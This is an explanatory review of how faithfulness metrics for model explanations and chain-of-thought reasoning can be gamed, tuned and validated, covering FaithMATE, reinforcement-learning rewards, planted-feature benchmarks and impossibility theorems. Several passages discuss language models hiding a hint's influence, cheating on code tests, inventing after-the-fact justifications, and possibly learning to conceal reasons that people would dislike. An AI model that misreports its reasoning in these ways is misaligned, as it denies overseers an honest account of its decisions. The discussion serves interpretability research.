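Siegel and colleagues call a metric $\alpha$-gameable if some model can reach an expected score of at least $\alpha$, given unlimited data, while $E$ is statistically independent of $I$, meaning that what the model mentions has no connection with what affected its answer.

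The simplest way to game the counterfactual test is to repeat the whole input as the explanation. The model then mentions every inserted word, so $E$ is always 1 and

$$P(E = 1 \mid I = 1) = 1$$

A model that mentions every inserted word would get a perfect score, even though its mentions are independent of the words' effects and so don't help a reader tell which words mattered. The test is therefore 1-gameable. A model that mentions each inserted word with probability 0.7, whatever its effect, would score 0.7.

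The obvious repair is to measure the correlation between $E$ and $I$, which is zero in the long run if they are independent. (If the model mentions everything, the correlation is undefined.) But the correlation depends on how often insertions change the prediction. Write $h$ for the share of influential words that the explanations mention, $f$ for the share of uninfluential words that they mention, and $k$ for the ratio of influential to uninfluential words. Then

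$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h - f)}{\sqrt{(hk + f)\,\big((1-h)k + 1 - f\big)}}$$

Suppose a model's short explanations mention 40% of the influential words and 5% of the others, while its long ones mention 80% and 30%.

| Share of insertions that change the prediction | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1.4% | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The long explanations score better when influential words are common and worse when such words are rare. The 1.4% rate is realistic, since Siegel and colleagues found it for a 72-billion-parameter model on one of their datasets. At that rate, a developer who trained a model to score well on the correlation would tend to get shorter explanations.

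To correct for length, Siegel and colleagues ask for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot $h$ against $f$ for each. Their score, F-AUROC, is the area under the outermost line through these points and the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The score is 0.5 when mentions are unrelated to influence and can rise to 1. In the example, the two kinds of explanation together give 0.79, no matter how rare influential words are.

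Siegel and colleagues evaluated 75 models from 13 families on three datasets of everyday reasoning. Within each family, larger models were generally more faithful, and all the metrics rose with task accuracy. F-AUROC was most closely related to accuracy. However, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, in which the training method predicted faithfulness better than size did. Siegel and colleagues also warn that on everyday questions, the reason that sounds best to people is often the one an accurate model uses. The trend they found may not extend to cases where a model has an incentive to hide its reasoning.

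The definition of gameability covers only strategies that ignore which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues inserted only adjectives and adverbs, so a model trained on their scores could learn to cite only adjectives and adverbs in its explanations. If the training also rewarded human approval, the model might learn to be faithful except when people would dislike the true reason.

### Training on one score and measuring the others

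Sun and colleagues tested what happens when developers do train on such scores, with a procedure they call FaithMATE:

1. The model writes 40 chains of thought for each question.
2. One metric scores them all, and the researchers keep the best and the worst.
3. They train the model either to imitate the best one (supervised fine-tuning) or to prefer the best to the worst (direct preference optimisation).
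4. They measure the trained model on all six metrics.

The models were Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, which are small by 2026 standards. The questions came from two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA for elementary science and LogiQA for logic. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, which left five target metrics and 60 trained models.

Preference training raised the target metric in 29 of 30 cases, and imitation raised it in 26 of 30. The table shows how often training on one of the four text-based tests improved scores on the other three, and how often it improved the unlearning score.

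| Trained on | Other text tests, OpenBookQA | Other text tests, LogiQA | Unlearning, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 12 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 10 of 12 |
| Adding a mistake | 7 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 9 of 12 |
| Filler | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 10 of 12 |
| Paraphrasing | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 11 of 12 |
| Total | 45 of 72 | 51 of 72 | 40 of 48 |

If gains and losses on the other text tests were equally likely, we would expect 36 gains in 72 cases. The clearest conflict was between adding a mistake and paraphrasing. Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on OpenBookQA. This makes some sense, because a model that reacts more strongly to one changed word may also react more to harmless rewording.

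Training on the unlearning score transferred more consistently, improving the text-based scores (now including CC-SHAP) in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend the unlearning score as the more reliable training target.

The advantage is smaller than these counts suggest. The LogiQA figure leaves out one training run that did exceptionally badly on the text-based scores; with it, the count is 24 of 30. CC-SHAP also rose in 54 of the 60 trained models, regardless of the training target, which inflates the total. On the four other text tests alone, training on unlearning helped in 36 of 48 cases (75%), compared with 96 of 144 (67%) for training on another text test. On OpenBookQA, training on filler or paraphrasing also produced larger average gains on the other three text tests (about 0.013) than training on unlearning did on all four (0.007).

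### Are the gains real?

Training on one metric raised the other scores more often than it lowered them, even when one metric changed the text and the other changed the weights. If training had only exploited quirks of the target metric, the other scores should have risen about as often as they fell, so tuning probably has a more general effect.

The general effect may not be greater faithfulness. Sun and colleagues don't report a comparison with models trained on randomly chosen chains of thought, so some of the gains could come from any further training on these questions. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose in all 30 cases, by an average of 7.8 percentage points with imitation and 6.3 with preference training. Better answers may have made the models more confident, and a more confident model can lose more confidence when its reasoning is cut. On LogiQA, accuracy rose in only 17 of 30 cases and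 hardly changed on average.

The gains were also small, averaging 0.020 across all the metrics with preference training and 0.013 with imitation. For the text tests, a gain of 0.020 means that altering the reasoning moves the answer's probability by two more percentage points than before.

Some of the losses were real too. When the researchers trained Gemma to prefer reasoning with good early-answering scores on LogiQA, its unlearning score fell from 0.511 to 0.445, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of −0.090 to −0.035. The interval accounts for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The early-answering score rose by 0.035, so a developer who reported only that score would have missed the larger fall in the unlearning score.

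### What the training changed in the text

To see what each metric rewarded, Sun and colleagues read the OpenBookQA answers whose scores rose most after preference training of Qwen. The largest gains on several text tests at once usually came from reasoning that agreed better with the final answer, which was sometimes wrong. Asked which brake pads would stop a car quickest, the original model argued for dry pads but chose wet ones. After training, it still chose wet pads, but claimed that water acts as a bonding agent and increases friction. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new reasoning fits the answer, but the model may have invented the claim about water to justify a choice it would have made anyway.

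Early answering also gave higher scores to reasoning that states its conclusion late. One question was how we can see that fur colour is inherited, and the correct answer was that kittens look like their parents. The original reasoning explained inheritance at the start, so cutting off the end did not change the answer and the score was 0.00. The trained model went through the options before choosing one and scored 0.96. Sun and colleagues interpret this as less post-hoc rationalisation, meaning less justification of an answer the model had already chosen. They may be right, but a model could get the same gain by moving the decisive sentence to the end.

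Eight answers improved greatly only on the test that adds a mistake. The original reasoning was correct but repetitive, and training cut its average length from 899 to 730 characters, leaving fewer restatements that could let the model recover from a wrong word. The answer then depends more on each remaining word, but the reasoning is not necessarily a more accurate account of how the model reached the answer.

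The largest gains on the unlearning score mostly came from different questions. Some, including one of 0.77, came with only slight changes in wording. Other answers tied the options more explicitly to the fact supplied with the question.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis by the study's first author, acknowledges that FaithMATE can't determine which metric is closest to genuine faithfulness. The tests also limit which questions FaithMATE can use. They need a fixed set of possible answers to detect whether the answer changes, and unlearning works poorly for mathematics and code because suppressing a number or operator in one step can disrupt the same operation elsewhere.

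### Combining models trained on different scores

Sun and colleagues tried to get the benefits of several metrics by merging models. They took the changes that training had made to the weights of two models and added both, with some scaling, to the original model. These are the results for Llama on OpenBookQA:

| Model | Early answering | Adding a mistake | Filler | Paraphrasing (best near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
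| Original | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Trained on early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Trained on filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| The two merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

The merged model's early-answering score rose by 0.256, more than three times the sum of the two separate gains. The two sets of weight changes point in moderately similar directions, so merging may work partly by moving the weights further in a shared direction. Scaling up one model's changes without merging would test this.

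Merging is only a partial remedy, because it made the conflict with paraphrasing worse. All six merged pairs of Llama models did worse than the original model on the paraphrasing test, including the three pairs in which one model had been trained on it. The merged models evidently became more sensitive to any change in their reasoning, including changes that should make no difference.

### Using faithfulness as a reward

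FaithMATE selects its examples before training because most of the scores are slow to compute. Reinforcement learning instead scores new answers throughout training, which gives a model more chances to discover what earns a reward. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites work in which rewarding only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Adding a reward for faithfulness therefore seems a natural fix.

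Training language models to score well on the faithfulness of their reasoning has proved difficult. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model improved on either faithfulness or correctness when trained on that reward alone, but correctness stagnated when it was trained on both together. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gave models that process images and text credit only for correct answers with consistent reasoning, and the models fell back on shortcuts instead of learning to tell valid reasoning from invalid. FaithMATE's accuracy gains on elementary science questions may therefore not carry over to this kind of training.

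Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. One of their methods stops the training signal from directly strengthening attention from answer words to the question, which encourages the model to reach its answer through its written reasoning. They report that models trained with their methods were more open about using hints in arithmetic problems and about cheating on code tests.

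They also found a reason to be careful with scores that remove the reasoning. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so 54.3% of the time. Yet hiding the reasoning shifted the DeepSeek model's answers more, so a developer using that shift as a score would have preferred the model that more often concealed the hint's influence. The comparison covers only two models, so it shows that the score can fail but not how often.

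Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on scores that compare how sensitive the answer is to the question with how sensitive it is to the reasoning. Their training methods directly alter something close to what these scores measure, so the tests with hints and code are better evidence that the methods work.

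## Tests kept out of the explanation method's reach

As Zhou and Shah point out, an explanation method can compute its own fidelity score, whereas a classifier has no access to the labels of its test images. To test an explanation method independently, a developer has to hold back from the tuning some of the inputs, a different metric, or a model whose workings the developer already knows.

### New inputs, new metrics and known answers

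If a method's lead in fidelity score came from fitting noise, the lead will shrink on new inputs. But testing on new inputs won't expose flaws in the metric itself, such as those that reward constant explanations or Hsia and colleagues' wrapper.

A new metric that doesn't share a formula's quirk can reveal that tuning has exploited it. But scores can also differ because the metrics measure different things. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Single words did best on comprehensiveness. Pairs of phrases did best on sufficiency and helped a second model most in predicting the classifier's outputs. A developer who switched explanation types and saw comprehensiveness improve but sufficiency worsen would not know whether the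 gain was spurious.

Tests with known answers are the most valuable of these tests because they can reveal a gap between the fidelity score and faithfulness. They also take the most work, since someone has to build a model and establish what it uses to produce its outputs.

### Planting a feature the model has to use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, used photographs of easily confused bird species to train models that had to rely on a known feature to score well. They kept each photograph's label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, so a classifier that relies on the bird alone has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% when $r = 0.5$. They then altered the photographs to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to the positive ones only. If a network reaches 95% accuracy on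 the 200 test photographs with $r = 0.5$, it must be using the watermark, because the probability of doing so by guessing is about $10^{-44}$.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration (blur, brightness, hue, noise and watermarks), and examined the 70% that passed 95% accuracy. A faithful saliency map for these networks should put nearly all its attribution in the altered area. SHAP was the best of the five explainers, but when alterations covered 40% of the image, it put only 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a random map.

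The network may also classify a photograph as negative because it has *no* watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct anywhere that an alteration could have appeared. They criticise the earlier benchmark in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) for requiring high attribution on an object that merely correlates with the label. A model could ignore the object and use the background, and the benchmark would then mark a correct explanation wrong.

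If $r$ is above 0.5, the bird carries some information too, and the Shapley value gives a range for the correct attribution. Suppose a network is always right with the watermark, right at most a fraction $r$ of the time with the bird alone, and right half the time with neither. Adding the watermark first raises accuracy by 0.5, and adding it second raises accuracy by at least $1-r$. Averaging these gains and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives the watermark at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. SHAP's attributions to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as they should, but its attributions to the other alterations didn't show this trend. These results are weaker evidence than the $r = 0.5$ result, because the bound applies to credit for accuracy, while SHAP explains single outputs.

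In the text experiments, Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A small recurrent network classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, yet gave the articles only 8.6% of its attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. The network mixes information between words before it applies attention, which probably explains how it could use the articles while giving most of its attention to other words.

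Rationale systems found these articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of the review carried the label. The rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles, but one of the two systems in particular missed some informative articles and selected uninformative ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that the uninformative articles had influenced the prediction.

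Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before any real analysis, in which researchers train a model that has to use a known feature and check that the chosen explainer finds it.

### Decision trees as an answer key for metrics

Researchers can also use known answers to test the metrics. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. A tree produces its output by checking one pixel at a time, so anyone can list the pixels it used. The researchers weighted each pixel by how well its check had sorted the training data (the reduction in "impurity"), treated the result as a perfect explanation, and scored it on four metrics. One set of images had textured backgrounds. The other had black backgrounds, so that blacking out pixels would create fewer inputs unlike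 the training images.

| Metric | Score they expected | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of these metrics is reliable enough for real use. The large changes between the two columns do suggest that unfamiliar inputs distort three of the metrics. (They write that all four got worse, but region perturbation barely moved.)

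The expected scores are less convincing. Region perturbation is an average fall in the output, and a perfect explanation need not make it exactly 1. The impurity weights are also a doubtful standard for judging explanations. Suppose a tree checks pixel A, then checks B if A is lit or C if A is dark. In an image with all three lit, the output is 1.0. Darkening A sends the image to the check on C, which also leads to 1.0, while darkening B lowers the output to 0.2. A can still have the larger impurity weight, because it may do more to sort the training images overall. The "perfect" explanation then ranks A above B and gets a correlation of −1, and that low score is arguably correct. The tree shows with certainty which pixels it checked, but not how much each one mattered to this output.

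### Invented birds

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50,500 images of 50 imaginary species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Some training images lack parts and are labelled with every species that the remaining parts fit, so a bird without a beak is not a new kind of input for the network. The researchers also know which sets of parts are enough to identify each species, so they can check whether an explanation covers one of those sets.

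Researchers tested 24 combinations of network and explainer. The explainers tended to identify the important parts but were weak at ranking them by how much removing each one changed the output. How well the explainers did relative to one another also depended on the network, so a result from one architecture may not hold for another.

The ranking test is a form of occlusion that removes whole body parts, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the model handles each part separately. An explainer with access to their rendering software could compute the answers and get a perfect score. The test stays out of reach only because ordinary explainers can't redraw the bird with a part, such as the beak, removed.

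### Do the results carry over to natural models?

An explainer might do better or worse on the models people use in practice than on networks trained on cartoon birds or watermarked terns. Hesse and colleagues reply that an explainer should at least explain a simple model truthfully, and they recommend using natural images alongside their synthetic ones. They also tried realistic backgrounds and textures, which the networks learned to ignore, and the results hardly changed. *AttributionLab* (2023), another fully synthetic benchmark, similarly defends its "primitive" settings as a laboratory for examining explainers before deployment.

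Failing a test with a planted feature is stronger evidence about an explainer than passing one. If an explainer misses the only informative feature in the data, there is little reason to trust it on a scan with thousands of possible cues. But an explainer that finds a planted watermark could still miss a cause spread over many pixels, or one that matters only in combination with another. Zhou and Shah note that such tests cover only the kinds of answer that someone can plant. The benchmarks are also public, so a developer can tune an explainer to them, and they are then no longer held out.

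### Does a metric give faithful explanations higher scores?

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, began from disagreements like one over the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four explanations, one metric ranked LIME's best and another ranked it worst. To choose between metrics, they defined the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ as

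$$D(F) = P\big(F(u) > F(v) \;\big|\; u \text{ is more faithful than } v\big)$$

where $u$ and $v$ explain the same prediction. They took $u$ from standard explainers such as LIME and integrated gradients, and filled $v$ with random numbers. If $u$ really is the more faithful one in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs, the estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best of six metrics, and metrics based on flipped decisions did worst.

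A metric used to choose between two reasonable settings of LIME should at least score real explanations above random ones, but metrics don't always do so. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), normalised versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency had average diagnosticities of only 0.394 and 0.349. "Soft" versions, which account for each word's importance, reached 0.529 and 0.462.

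Random numbers don't work for written explanations, because random text isn't an explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited facts stored in language models. In one edited model, Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both models should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only for the first. A good metric should score that explanation higher for the first model than for the second.

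They tested seven metrics, including most of those that developers have used to train models for faithful reasoning. These are the results for the five that apply to chains of thought, on two of the four tasks:

| Metric | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
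| Adding a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |

The filler test looks excellent for one model but worse than chance for Gemma, so tuning Gemma's explanations against it would risk making them less faithful. Paraphrasing was the most consistent test, scoring above 0.5 in all eight combinations of task and model, though the difference from 0.5 was statistically significant in only five.

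Metrics with yes-or-no outcomes scored close to zero because they usually gave both explanations the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. The low scores don't mean that these metrics rated unfaithful explanations higher. Measuring the size of the change in probability instead raised the filler metric's score for Qwen on fact-checking from 0.008 to 0.824.

All of this depends on the edits having worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. The models nearly always did in fact-checking, but less than half the time in the analogy task, so the analogy scores mean little.

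The main results come from edits made by putting the new facts in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava also tried changing Qwen's weights, and report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of fact-checking scores. That figure is misleading because two yes-or-no metrics, which score near zero under both methods, account for nearly all the agreement. The correlation for the other six scores is about −0.37. Filler's score also falls from 0.824 to 0.459 between the two methods. The study gives good reason to distrust these metrics but does not rank them dependably.

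### Whether explanations help people find faults

A developer can also set scores aside and test whether the explanations help people do a task better. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as faulty if, when they added the signal to images from other classes, it assigned more than 85% of them to the class associated with that signal. For normal classifiers, that share had to stay below 10% for every signal.

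The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some participants saw saliency maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and some saw scores for how much the classifier relied on named concepts. A control group saw only the predictions. About half the participants had trained a model before. None of the explanations helped participants detect the fault unless they had been told about possible spurious signals. Even then, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible signals.

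Comparing faulty and normal classifiers on images without the signal didn't conclusively reveal the fault, partly because a saliency map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Saliency maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the signal even though the classifier ignored it. A test of whether explanations are useful therefore has to include sound models too, since an explanation that made people reject every model would look like a success on the faulty ones.

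*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explainers may reveal unknown spurious signals. It compares explainers on faulty and normal models in a way that works for every type of explanation. But a measurable difference between two models' explanations doesn't quite meet a developer's needs, because the developer usually has only one model and has to recognise the problem without a normal one for comparison.

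### What tuning SHAP or integrated gradients can't guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove limits on explainers that are complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

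Suppose a model whose only feature is income gives an applicant earning $50,000 a 0.6 probability of approval, and gives the baseline, an income of zero, a probability of 0.2. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.4, the difference between the two. But the probability could rise steadily with income, or it could peak at $45,000 and be falling by $50,000. A slightly higher income would help the applicant in the first case and hurt in the second, yet the explanation would be identical.

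The theorem generalises this. Someone wants to use the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has near an input. If the possible models include simple piecewise linear ones, and the baseline can lie outside the region of interest, then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

where the two terms are the worst-case probabilities of recognising each behaviour correctly. Tossing a coin also gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The proof constructs a model with any desired behaviour near the input and any desired attribution, by adjusting the model further away. Choosing a different baseline of this kind doesn't escape the result, so this isn't a problem that developers can tune away.

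The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

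The theorem doesn't cover every case. SHAP and integrated gradients recover the behaviour of linear models exactly, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. The theorem also doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about the quantity it defines, each feature's share of the difference from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they cite it as proof that attribution methods must disagree. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with correlated features, but also a positive result for attributions to groups of features.

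Nor does the theorem rule out asking the model directly. To find out whether an output responds to one feature, a developer can try $n$ random values of it. If the output can change no faster than $L$ times the feature, the probability of detecting a response of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$ is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five tries give 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten features. That is feasible for a developer who suspects a specific cause, such as a ten-pixel watermark, but not for a search through every possible cause.

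### One revision cycle

Suppose a developer wants to improve LIME's explanations of a sentiment classifier. A cycle that keeps some tests out of reach could go like this:

1. Write down what the explanations should tell people, then fix the target metric, how it removes words, and the smallest gain worth having.
2. Set aside new reviews, a second metric and some models with planted words. Ideally, a colleague chooses the words and keeps them secret.
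3. Score a random ranking and the untuned explainer as baselines. Run a randomisation test to screen out explanations that ignore the model.
4. Set a limit on the number of variants, which also avoids late revisions that make explanations worse. Log every variant, including the failures.
5. Choose one variant, then open the held-out tests once and report all the results.

Here are invented results after 20 variants:

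| Test | Random ranking | Untuned LIME | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness − sufficiency, tuning reviews | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Comprehensiveness − sufficiency, new reviews | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Infidelity, new reviews (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| Share of planted words found | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

A third of the apparent gain disappears on new reviews. Luck could account for about that much, since the best of 20 equally good variants would appear to gain 0.028 if each score had an independent error of 0.015. The remaining 0.04 looks like a real improvement on the metric. But infidelity hardly changes, and the variant finds fewer of the words that the planted models use. If that drop is well outside the margin of error, the developer should keep the untuned version. Tuning again until the planted-word result improves would make that result another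 target metric, so the next cycle needs new planted words.

Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist covers different ground. Its ten items ask researchers to state:

- the model and the output they are explaining
- what counts as a feature
- the baseline
- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the path or sampling method
- which axioms hold
- the computing budget and random seeds
- the result of a randomisation test
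- one faithfulness score and one stability score
- the known failure modes that may apply

The first five items on the checklist establish what an attribution means, which the cycle above only touches on in its first step. But the checklist has no item on how many variants the researchers tried, when they chose the metric, or whether they had tuned the explainer on it. Researchers could report the best of 500 settings, scored on the same inputs they used to select it, and still complete all ten items.
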